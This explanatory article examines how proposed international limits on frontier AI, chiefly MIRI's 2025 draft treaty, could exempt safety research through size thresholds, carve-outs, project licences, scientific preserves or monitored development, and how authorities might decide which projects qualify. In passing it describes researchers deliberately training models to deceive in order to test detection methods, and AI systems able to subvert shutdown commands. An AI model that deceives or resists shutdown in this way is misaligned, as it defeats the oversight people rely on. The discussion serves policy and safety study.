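# Licensed exemptions for safety research under international limits on frontier AI

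## Why limits on frontier AI raise the question of safety research

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Some researchers and politicians want states to limit its development because they fear companies will build systems beyond human control before anyone knows how to make them safe. An international limit would be a binding agreement between states that caps, halts or otherwise restricts this development. No such agreement exists, and every scheme described below is a proposal.

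Safety research is work meant to reduce the risks of AI systems. It includes alignment research (trying to make systems pursue the aims their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluation (testing what a model can do and tends to do). This work uses much the same chips, models and training methods as work to make AI more capable, so a rule against building stronger models will usually stop some safety research too. Several proposals would therefore add an exemption that lets safety researchers do what the limit otherwise forbids.

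### What a limit would restrict

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop progress towards artificial superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft is a good running example because it gives specific numbers, though Scher and colleagues call them guesses.

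Most of the numbers concern training. A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights, which are billions of internal values. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A compute cap forbids training runs above a stated number of FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use computation as a stand-in. They treat post-training separately. This is further training after the first, largest phase, and in the draft it includes any new training of a model that predates the agreement.

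| Size of training run | Rule in the draft | Time to reach it on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 FLOP | The developer reports the run in advance; inspectors approve and monitor it | 7.3 days |
| Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban on post-training | about 73 days |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | about 2 years |

The last column explains the draft's other main number, 16 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one NVIDIA H100, an AI chip. Parties would have to declare every cluster above that size and place it in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips calculate at low (8-bit) precision and run at half their peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. On those assumptions, someone with 16 undeclared chips could pass the monitoring threshold in a week but would need two years to pass the threshold for the ban. The 73-day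 figure, which follows from the same rate but is not theirs, suggests that the post-training limit is the easiest of the bans to break on hidden hardware.

These limits would restrict AI development immediately. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the proposed threshold, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24. People could keep using those models but could not train successors of the same size or heavily retrain the old ones. The cluster limit is 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university lab owns. The rule would affect few hobbyists, but an academic group that studies AI safety might well use a cluster about as large as the limit.

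### Why a compute cap weakens

A fixed cap on computation restrains AI capability less as algorithms improve, because reaching a given level of performance then takes less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls to a third each year. If that continued, a run of 10^24 FLOP would after three years match the performance that required 27 times as much computation, 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, at the start. Only about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025.

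Lowering the limits at the same pace would soon become impractical. After three years the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about 0.6. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so inspectors would then be looking for groups of two to six home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines, and they think it would be wrong to try.

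Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, considers how the same erosion would help a developer that cheats. He assumes that the computation needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, if the leading developer stands still, a rogue project with a tenth of its computing power catches up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. His figure agrees with MIRI's, but both come from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Progress also might not continue at the historical rate during a halt. Carlsmith expects it to slow if fewer people work on capabilities and have fewer chips for experiments, though AI systems that do AI research could speed it up.

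Progress can also come in jumps that an average doesn't show. According to the same study, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A treaty's inspectors would have little warning of an advance like that.

For these reasons the draft restricts research as well as hardware. Its restricted research covers:

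- better methods for training general-purpose systems, where these would significantly raise capability or dramatically cut the computation required;
- methods for spreading training over scattered sites, or for slipping under the FLOP limits;
- advances in the making of AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international technical body would classify each restricted activity as either "controlled", which it would review and monitor, or "prohibited", which nobody could do, fund, teach or publish. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they defend it here because AI capability grows from both computation and algorithms, so limiting only one would let capability keep growing through the other.

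### How safety research falls under the rules, and why the draft needs it

That list does not mention alignment work, but the rules can still restrict the training and methods it relies on. Suppose a group invents a training method that makes models less likely to deceive their users. To test it, the group has to train a model with it. Above 10^22 FLOP the draft allows only techniques on an approved list, and a new technique is by definition not on it yet. If the group tests the method on an existing frontier model, the retraining counts as post-training and may not exceed 10^23 FLOP. If it compares models of increasing size to see whether some kind of misbehaviour grows with scale, the series has to stop at 10^24 FLOP. A method that makes a general-purpose model more reliable may also make it more capable, so research on the method could itself be restricted.

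Most of these restrictions would not apply to other safety work. The draft's definition of a training run covers only processes that change a model's weights, so inspecting an existing model's weights or testing it with prompts would not count. A researcher doing this work would still have to use a monitored facility if she needed more than 16 H100-equivalents. How much the limits would hinder safety research therefore depends on the kind of research, and people who disagree about exemptions often have different kinds in mind.

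The harm to safety research matters because the draft relies on that research to end the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, though they leave the details open to debate. These include an alignment field with a record, over years, of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. An agreement that stifled alignment research would prevent its own restrictions from being lifted. The draft lets the technical body authorise exemptions, including one for safety evaluations.

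Carlsmith gives a second reason why safety research matters to the case for a halt. During a halt, people go on dying and civilisation stays exposed to other catastrophes that safe superintelligence might prevent. He estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year and that the annual risk of such a catastrophe is about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks entirely, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. The calculation is crude and assumes a halt that works perfectly. Still, it implies that the value of each further year depends on how fast the risk is falling. If nobody learned anything about alignment during a halt, something else would have to reduce the risk for further delay to be worthwhile.

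### Whether alignment research needs frontier models

Carlsmith wants any system of restraint to leave room for alignment research on actual AI systems, which he regards as the key goal of the time gained. Compute is fairly easy to monitor but algorithmic research is not, so he thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of maintaining a halt for a few years, perhaps decently longer, but doubts it could do so for decades. Human alignment researchers are too few and too slow to solve a hard problem in that time. He would therefore have AI systems do much of the research, which means the agreement must provide access to sufficiently capable models and the chips to run them.

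Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplies the premise of MIRI's draft, would spend the time differently. As Carlsmith reports their position, they think that even the best present-day researchers are not clever enough to solve alignment. Humanity should first find ways to enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to the people who result. On this view an exemption for alignment research on frontier models buys little and risks a breakthrough in capability along the way. (Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky has elsewhere supported interpretability research, so the opposition may not extend to all safety work.)

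Carlsmith replies that enhancing biological brains would probably take more than a decade, that enhanced humans would still be scarce and slow compared with machines, and that they too might eventually have to experiment on real AI systems. This reply is good if halts are short, but much weaker if a halt could last several decades.

Scher and colleagues also doubt the plan because early systems with human-level abilities may be unable to solve superintelligence alignment quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them creates the danger that the research is meant to remove. The plan works only if the AI systems doing the research are themselves aligned, or if humans can extract useful work from misaligned ones. Scher and colleagues think both conditions are unlikely to hold, and that it would be hard to justify confidence in either.

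These are reasons not to rely entirely on automated alignment research, but they do not show that access to capable models is useless to human researchers. One of the draft's own premises supports such access. The draft predicts that much harder alignment problems will appear only at advanced levels of capability, where humanity could not recover from a failure. If that is right, researchers confined to small models would struggle to build the record that the draft asks for, but allowing them to work on large models would bring them close to the danger. Both camps rely on forecasts of how hard alignment is, how long a halt can last, and what a model of a given size will reveal. This leaves a stronger case for exemptions that someone can tighten or widen as evidence comes in than for fixing the answer in a treaty text.

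Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence just by being run. But they warn that once a model can automate much of AI development, a treaty would have to control running models as well as training them. Automated alignment research consists largely of running capable models, so a later agreement could restrict far more safety work than the 2025 draft does.

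### Where politics stood in December 2026

By December 2026, governments were discussing AI risk but had made very few binding commitments. After Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents in its account of the meeting. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes these as confidence-building measures without enforcement or verification, not as arms control. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two countries also plan to use the dialogue to share testing methods. MIRI places secure channels between officials early in its staged path to a treaty, well before any negotiated limit on training.

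A second Trump–Xi meeting that autumn, in Shenzhen in November, produced an understanding that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. Donald Trump's position is unclear. He said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but VOA also quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation". The White House accord with AI companies is voluntary.

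On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he also outlined possible legislation to pace frontier development, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Even this modest rule would need to specify whether alignment researchers could use the model during the wait, since they might want its help. Amodei still calls a stop or a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

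Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would outlaw superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and commit the United States to seek international agreements to the same end. The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command, and someone would have to do that technical work on advanced models during the pause. Sanders intends to reintroduce the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats will then control Congress and Trump the White House. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), this division leaves the scope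 and timing of any law uncertain.

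## Forms an exemption can take

An agreement that limits frontier AI could still allow safety research in at least six ways. The simplest is to exempt small projects. A carve-out exempts a whole class of activity, such as safety evaluation, whoever carries it out. A project licence exempts one named project, on conditions and for a fixed time. States could also reserve a research facility for work that is illegal elsewhere, or give one international project the sole right to build advanced systems. Finally, they could let companies keep developing frontier AI as long as inspectors can see everything they do. Safety researchers would then need no special permission until the states agreed to a pause.

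| Form | What people may do | What they must show first | If the judgement is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small work left outside | Anything below a size limit that no other rule forbids | Nothing | Inspectors may never hear of it; states can lower the limit for the future |
| Carve-out | Any activity in the class | That the activity belongs to the class | Everyone in the class can use the gap until states close it |
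| Project licence | The work in one approved plan | The plan, its risks and its safeguards | The certifying body stops one project, but the staff keep what they learned |
| Reserved facility | Declared work on chips kept at the site | What each workload will do | Operators switch off chips whose location everyone knows |
| Single international project | Development forbidden to everyone else | Whatever its charter requires | The most capable system in the world may be the one that fails |
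| Monitored development | Most frontier development | Declared compute and research open to inspection | All parties see the problem, but several may already have the dangerous capability |

Real proposals mix these forms. MIRI's draft treaty alone contains versions of the first three.

### Small projects and whole classes

Under Article IV(3) of the draft by Scher and colleagues, anyone may carry out a training run below 10^22 FLOP without reporting it or asking for approval. This leaves room for a good deal of alignment research. A university group could, for example, test a new way to discourage deception on a large, openly released model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a fragment of text) that the model processes. A run of 10^22 FLOP could retrain a model with 70 billion weights on about 24 billion tokens, far more text than most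 fine-tuning experiments use.

Article VIII still limits this freedom, because it covers research of any size, while Article IV covers training runs. If the group's method also made general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, the work would count as restricted research even if it used a single chip.

This arrangement requires no proof in advance, so if the limit is too high, the evidence will come late. The draft allows the Director-General, who heads the treaty's technical body, to lower the FLOP limits immediately when waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, approves it. A lower limit would stop the next training run but would not affect models that people had already trained and copied.

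An exemption can depend on the purpose of the work, and Anthropic already applies one of this kind to itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Safety and security researchers may use it during those two weeks once the company has confirmed that it is safe to use internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei's proposed law on waiting periods raises the question of whether alignment researchers could use a model during the wait, which Anthropic has answered only for its own voluntary rule. The hard part of any treaty version would be convincing a rival or a foreign government that a company's safety teams do only safety work, which Anthropic has not had to do.

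Two weeks is also short enough that the answer matters little. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei may lengthen the wait. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a lag of nine months on the models that companies use for AI research. If safety teams were exempt from a lag that long, they would have sole use of their company's best model for most of a year, and anyone who could claim the label "safety" would gain much more from it.

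A pause is far easier to check if it has no exemptions. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for American regulators, beginning with a temporary halt to improvements in frontier models. The government could enforce the halt by making companies use all their compute for inference, which means running existing models for customers. Inspectors would only have to establish that the compute was used for nothing else. Alignment experiments would stop too, which may be tolerable because the group sees this option as a stopgap until rules exist under which training can resume.

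*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares that pause with a variant that exempts safety research. Let x, s and i be the shares of a company's compute that go to capability research, safety research and inference. The plain pause sets x and s to zero and i to 1. In the variant, x falls to zero, customers keep what they had, and safety research inherits the compute that capability research gives up:

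x = 0, s = s₀ + x₀, i = i₀

where the subscript marks the shares before the pause. Suppose a company had been spending 40% of its compute on capability research, 10% on safety and 50% on customers. (These numbers are only for illustration.) Its safety teams would now have 50%, five times as much as before. In exchange, inspectors would have to confirm that dedicated capability research had stopped and that the compute assigned to safety was really doing safety research. In this example a mistake about the second point could hide a capability programme larger than the one the pause had shut down.

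### What MIRI's carve-out leaves out

The MIRI draft comes closest to exempting safety research by name in Article IV(4). This provision lets the technical body authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General deems safe, though either the United States or China can veto them. A carve-out may permit supervised training runs above the 10^24 FLOP limit. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, it may instead create a presumption that the body will approve them.

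This list includes evaluations but not training with new alignment methods. That seems backwards for an exemption from limits on training, because evaluators can do much of their work without changing a model's weights. The exemption is still of some use to them, since they sometimes retrain a model to bring out abilities it would not otherwise display. A group with a new alignment method would have to argue that its project belongs among the other activities "deemed safe".

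That test is poorly suited to safety research. Alignment researchers sometimes train a model to deceive to find out whether their methods detect or remove the deception. Such a project could be very useful for safety without being obviously safe, and usefulness does not count under the article. A Director-General who applied the wording strictly would approve a large model for reading medical scans but refuse the deception experiment.

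Even with a carve-out, the group would need its technique to be on the approved list, because Article IV(5) contains no exception for exempted activities. The draft has no way to approve a technique for one experiment only. The technical body could add the new technique to the list, but this would open it to every approved developer before the experiment had shown whether it works and what else it does.

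The exemption may also fail to cover retraining. Article IV(4) refers to the ban on training above 10^24 FLOP but not to the separate ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP. An alignment group that wants to modify an existing frontier model needs relief from the lower limit, and it is unclear whether a carve-out could provide it. Scher and colleagues leave many details to annexes that negotiators would write later, and a sentence or two could fix each of these gaps if someone notices them. Under the current text, an official who read it literally would reject much of the research that is supposed to end the halt.

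Article VIII(3) sorts restricted research into "controlled" and "prohibited". Scher and colleagues do not present it as an exemption, but it may be more useful to alignment researchers than the carve-out. People may continue controlled research under monitoring. The controlled category applies to methods, so it can cover a training technique that makes models both more reliable and more capable. Researchers can ask the technical body to clarify or move the boundary between the two categories. But the draft contains no test for deciding which category a method belongs in, and it gives no preference to work with a safety purpose.

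If the body classes a method as controlled when it should be prohibited, the research may produce a capability advance under supervision. Reviewers can then see the advance and reclassify the work, although nobody can unlearn the result. If the body wrongly prohibits a method, the research stops and evidence of the mistake becomes very hard to collect. This difference is a good reason to class doubtful alignment work as controlled at first and prohibit it later if necessary.

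### Approving one project at a time

A project licence would avoid the difficulty with the approved list, since a certifying body could allow a technique in one laboratory without allowing it everywhere. The closest provision in the MIRI draft requires developers to get approval for each training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The developer submits the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation, and inspectors must agree in writing before the run starts. The technical body can approve a set of small changes in advance, ask for copies of the model at intermediate stages, and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour.

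These conditions would suit a licence well, but the draft attaches them to single runs, and alignment research rarely consists of just one. A group studying how misbehaviour grows with scale might train a dozen models, choosing later ones based on earlier results, and the draft would require separate approval for each. A project licence could cover the whole series, set a limit on the largest model, and specify a result that would oblige the group to stop and report.

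Some record of this kind is necessary because of how inspectors are likely to check compliance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes an automated review of the code on declared chips, which would establish that every AI algorithm in use is either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI, without exposing the developer's secrets to human inspectors. A new method for aligning frontier models is neither known nor irrelevant, so an honest alignment project would fail every time. The reviewers would need a description of the approved work to compare with what the chips are running.

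A licence would also protect the researchers. Article II of the MIRI draft requires states to presume that unauthorised development above the training limits aims at superintelligence. The draft allows sanctions and, eventually, other measures to disrupt such projects. If an alignment group exceeded a limit because it had misunderstood a carve-out, its government could end up defending it against the charge of pursuing superintelligence. A group with a licence could point to what the certifying body had allowed.

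Licensing each project separately limits the damage from a false approval to one project, and the certifying body can learn from the first few licences before it grants larger ones. But a small number of officials would have to examine every proposal and understand research at the forefront of the field, and researchers would have to specify in advance what they hope to discover.

### Scientific preserves

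Under a licence, inspectors must follow approved projects wherever they take place. An alternative is to bring the projects to a few places that inspectors already watch. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere included this idea in their plan for a "hardwired pause", published as a working paper in October 2026. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain the plan in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus.

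Governments would stop the production of chips that can train new frontier models and let manufacturers make inference-only chips instead, which would run existing models efficiently but be impractical for training. Governments would also register the training-capable chips already in use, check that nobody trains on them and phase them out as replacements arrive. Holliday suggests a pause of about ten years, with both the United States and China taking part. After a few years, most of the world's AI hardware would be unsuitable for training, so the pause would not depend on inspectors spotting each forbidden run.

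It would be unsuitable for much alignment research as well. Some inference-only chips would have the weights of an approved model built into the hardware. People could question such a model and study its answers, but any experiment that changes weights, such as retraining, would need other chips. Three of the paper's authors write in Mint that, with enough cooperation, states could set up internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would use training-capable chips for declared, transparent workloads.

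The article describes the preserve in one sentence and does not discuss who could enter it, how many chips it would hold, or whether researchers there could train something more capable than the models outside. It also does not require the research to be about safety. A biologist with a transparent workload would have as good a claim as an alignment researcher, so a preserve designed this way would largely avoid arguments over what counts as safety research. If demand for the chips exceeded supply, whoever ran it might have to settle those arguments anyway.

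States could limit the size of a preserve as a safeguard. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. A preserve with 1,000 such chips would take 33 to 50 years to do the same amount of computation, so its staff could not secretly reproduce a frontier training run even if inspectors missed something. The safeguard would weaken as training methods improved, and a site where many people study training is one of the likelier places for that to happen. Carlsmith's estimate of about four and a half years for a project with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would therefore be a more prudent guide than 33 years.

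Hardware is a smaller difficulty. Over a ten-year pause, a preserve would have to rely on ageing chips or receive new ones. New ones would require a factory with permission to make training-capable chips, but the hardwired pause is strong because there are no such factories. A stockpile set aside at the start might be enough for a small preserve, but probably not for the large programme of automated alignment research Carlsmith envisions.

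### One international project, or none

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further in 2023 with *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that performs about as well as people across all kinds of mental work. Their consortium would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. It would focus on safety, keep its work highly secure and share the benefits among its members. Companies outside the consortium could still build narrow systems for particular tasks. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis set aside the question of whether states would agree.

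With a consortium, the permission belongs to an institution. Unless its charter required further reviews, outsiders would judge the consortium only once, when they founded it, and its own staff and members would then decide what to train. Under a licence or a preserve, the people who approve the work are separate from those who do it. In a consortium they could easily become the same people, and nobody else would have a comparable system for checking its claims.

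Miotti's draft treaty from the same year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), is much more cautious about what an international body may do. Each state would prohibit AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" that starts at 10^24 FLOP, the number MIRI chose two years later for its ban on training. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. The draft has no exemption for safety evaluation or any other safety work above the Moratorium Threshold.

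Miotti's cap is much harsher than MIRI's in one respect, because it prohibits possessing and using models above the cap as well as developing them. A researcher who wanted to study the internal workings of DeepSeek-V3 would break the rules by having a copy. Safety research that MIRI's limits hardly affect, such as interpretability and testing with prompts, would become illegal on the models where it matters most.

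Miotti does want the research to continue somewhere. Under the draft treaty, states would negotiate in good faith to create an international agency that would enforce the treaty and study how to control highly powerful AI systems. The agency could lift the moratorium if it found compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level and superintelligent AI safely. But none of the draft's substantive articles lets the agency exceed the cap. It would have to work in some country, and every member state would have promised to prohibit systems above the cap on its territory. Unless the negotiators who set up the agency wrote an exception, it would have to prove that it can control systems it may not build or possess.

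### Development under full monitoring

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, postpones the difficulty by letting frontier development continue at monitored sites for some years before a pause for alignment research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which cites the group, outlines a scenario with this structure. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI systems have reached the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, both sides declare their compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

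Before 2035, an alignment researcher in this scenario needs no exemption to train a large model, because such training is still legal at a monitored site. After 2035 she needs one, but she also has far more to work with than MIRI would allow her, because she gets five years with systems as good as the best human experts, which could do much of the research themselves. This is close to what Carlsmith wants from the time a halt would provide.

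Monitoring on this scale could also change what states need to forbid. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the frontier companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. This access would probably let them check detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems that do AI research autonomously. States could then restrict particular kinds of work and rely less on limits on total computation, so much safety research would never come under the limit. However, the companies would have to open their records to a foreign competitor's government, which few are likely to welcome.

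*Agreements Have a Clock* makes a strategic argument for continuing safety research during the pause. It models the agreement as a game between two countries that both stop advancing capability but continue safety work. Under the paper's assumptions about what each country wants, both are better off because neither loses ground to the other, both save on development costs, and the risk of catastrophe falls.

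The same paper warns that an agreement lasts only while each country has time to respond if it finds out that the other has secretly moved ahead. Compute keeps growing even when everyone obeys the pause, so a country that cheats later takes less time to reach the frozen frontier than one that cheats at the beginning. The research exemption could add to this problem because automated alignment research needs many chips, which could be used for other things in an emergency. A five-year pause with a large safety programme might therefore need tighter monitoring in its last year than in its first.

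If Plan A pauses at the wrong point, the mistake is serious. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone creates a system that can automate AI research, but Plan A would pause later, when AI reaches the level of top human experts. Dangerous models would already exist by then, although inspectors would know where they were, which is a real advantage over discovering them in a secret laboratory.

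### Whether anyone can safely exceed the cap

All the stronger forms of exemption face the same objection. States would adopt a cap because nobody knows how to build more powerful systems safely. An international body does not know either, so it should not have permission to try. Scher and colleagues write that nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to align advanced AI with human values. Even a consortium that freed its staff from commercial pressure, guarded its models well and employed the best people in the field might still be unable to tell whether the next system it trained would do what they wanted. It would also have a budget, and its member governments would expect results.

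If the cap works, there is no race, and if the consortium does not build its next model, no one else will. So although one careful laboratory is probably safer than several in a race, as supporters of a single project sometimes reply, this does not answer the objection.

A better reply is that the cap was deliberately set below the point where danger is expected to begin. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP to leave a margin for error, given the algorithms of 2025. Dozens of models above that cap are already in use, so a body that retrained one to test an alignment method would exceed a legal limit but would not necessarily face unfamiliar risks. Article IV(4) already allows supervised runs above the ban threshold for activities that the Director-General deems safe. MIRI also lists a globally monitored development project among its possible conditions for ending the halt. It disagrees with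 the consortium mainly about order, because it wants a proven science of alignment before anyone builds further, while a consortium would develop that science as it built.

This reply justifies some exemptions above the cap, even on MIRI's own premises, but it has two limits. First, because training methods improve, the body could not rely on a FLOP count alone. It would have to keep the rest of the training recipe fixed while it varied the alignment method, and test the model at intermediate stages in case its abilities rose anyway. Second, the reply does not justify going beyond every existing model. The objection still applies almost entirely in that case, unless researchers can safely contain and use a system they have not managed to align, which MIRI doubts.

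The range of existing models has also grown considerably since MIRI chose its numbers. If Astra's chips were only as fast as H100s and ran as efficiently as Scher and colleagues assume, Fithian's estimate would put Astra's training at about 10^27 FLOP or more, a thousand times the threshold of the proposed ban. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models could safely stay in use, and that judgement does not cover a model like Astra. An exemption for models up to "the current frontier" would therefore permit much more now than it would have then. A safer ceiling is a named set of older models that many people have used and tested, which the certifying body could extend one model at a time.

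## Which projects count as safety research

Most of these exemptions require an authority, the certifying body, to decide whether a project is safety research. It could consider what the applicants intend, which techniques they use, what they will produce, or how the work would change safety relative to capability. These tests often give different results for the same project.

### MIRI's rule ignores safety

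Article VIII(1) of the MIRI draft has no separate category for safety research, so no one has to decide which projects qualify. Alignment research has to meet the same standard as any other work on general-purpose systems. The article restricts research only if it would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification. It does not restrict research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, that does not advance general abilities.

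One advantage of this approach is that officials don't need to judge anyone's motives or agree on what safety means. Another is that much safety research falls outside the rule. But the article relies on the words "materially", "significantly" and "dramatically" without attaching numbers to them, and it makes no allowance for benefits. It treats a method that makes models slightly more capable and much less deceptive the same as one that only makes them slightly more capable. Such mixed effects are common. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made chatbots both better behaved and more useful.

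Article IX of the draft would also let the United States and China place auditors inside organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research. Alignment laboratories would be obvious candidates.

### Four possible tests

Under a purpose test, a project qualifies if its stated aim is to reduce a named risk from AI. The test is easy to apply, but it admits any capability project with a safety rationale, including one whose staff sincerely believe in it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Safetywashing* how work by safety teams or famous safety researchers is often labelled safety research by default, even when the same work by other authors would look like ordinary capability research. The test also excludes useful work by people who never describe it as safety research, such as engineers who make models more reliable.

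Under a method test, a project qualifies if it uses only techniques on an approved list, such as inspecting a model's weights or testing it with prompts. Inspectors can check the project's code against the list. However, like MIRI's list of approved techniques, the test excludes new techniques, and it allows familiar ones to be used for purposes other than safety. For example, an interpretability tool could help a company find out which training data makes its models most capable.

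Under an output test, a project qualifies if everything it plans to deliver is of an accepted kind, such as a report on a model's dangerous abilities or a program that detects deception. The test would wrongly exclude a project that has to build something harmful to study it, and would admit one that delivers a harmless report but whose staff learn a better way to train models.

A net-effect test compares two changes. Let ΔS be the expected improvement in safety and ΔC the expected gain in general capability, both measured against what would happen without the project. One version admits a project if ΔS is large relative to ΔC. That suits a funder who wants safety to advance faster than capability, but it is dangerous under a treaty, because a large enough safety gain would excuse any capability gain. A better version for a treaty sets a ceiling, c:

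ΔS > 0 and ΔC ≤ c

Article VIII(1) amounts to the second condition without the first, and with no value for c.

The net-effect test uses the right criterion, but someone has to forecast both quantities before the research begins. The test also works poorly for research that only produces knowledge, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities. This testing does not make the model safer, so ΔS is zero unless officials count information that helps people avoid a danger.

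### The tests on five cases

The table applies these definitions to five kinds of project. Its verdicts are based on the assumptions that the approved methods are established ways of inspecting and testing models, that the approved outputs exclude dangerous models, and that the net-effect test uses a ceiling. No authority has made such decisions, so the verdicts could change if any of these assumptions is wrong.

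| Project | Purpose | Method | Output | Net effect | MIRI's Article VIII(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability on an existing frontier model | Admit | Admit | Admit | Admit if information counts as a safety gain | Unrestricted unless the findings would significantly improve training |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Admit | Admit prompting, refuse retraining | Admit a report, refuse a retrained model | Admit if information counts | Unrestricted in most cases |
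| Small model trained to misbehave | Admit | Refuse | Refuse | Admit if information counts | Unrestricted |
| New method for supervising stronger models | Admit | Refuse because it is new | Admit | Unknown before a trial | Restricted if it significantly improves general training |
| AI agents that do alignment research | Admit | Refuse because nobody can list their techniques in advance | Admit | Unknown before a trial | Depends on what the agents discover |

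Officials using the purpose test would admit all five, so the test cannot separate good applications from bad ones. Requiring a signed statement of purpose could still be worthwhile, since a false one would give the authorities grounds to act later.

The method and output tests work worst for small misbehaving models, which researchers need to check their detection methods. The technique and the product both look bad, but a small model that lies does little to advance AI capability. MIRI's rule handles this case well because it doesn't depend on how the technique or product looks.

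MIRI's rule works less well for research on supervising AI. This field, often called scalable oversight, looks for ways to judge AI work that people cannot fully check, for example by having other AI systems criticise it. Such methods may be essential for controlling stronger models, but they may also make models stronger, because a developer who can judge difficult answers more accurately can train on them more effectively. Deciding whether a particular method deserves an exemption would require measuring both effects.

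A certifying body could reasonably use the method test for projects that leave a model's weights unchanged and the net-effect test for projects that train models. The method test is quick, and its mistakes on the first kind of project do fairly little harm, although someone would still have to consider what others could do with the findings. The net-effect test takes more work, but the work is justified when a project trains models.

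### AI agents as alignment researchers

The fifth case has now occurred. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported the results of giving alignment research to agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. Kirchner works at Anthropic and Chen was in its fellowship programme.

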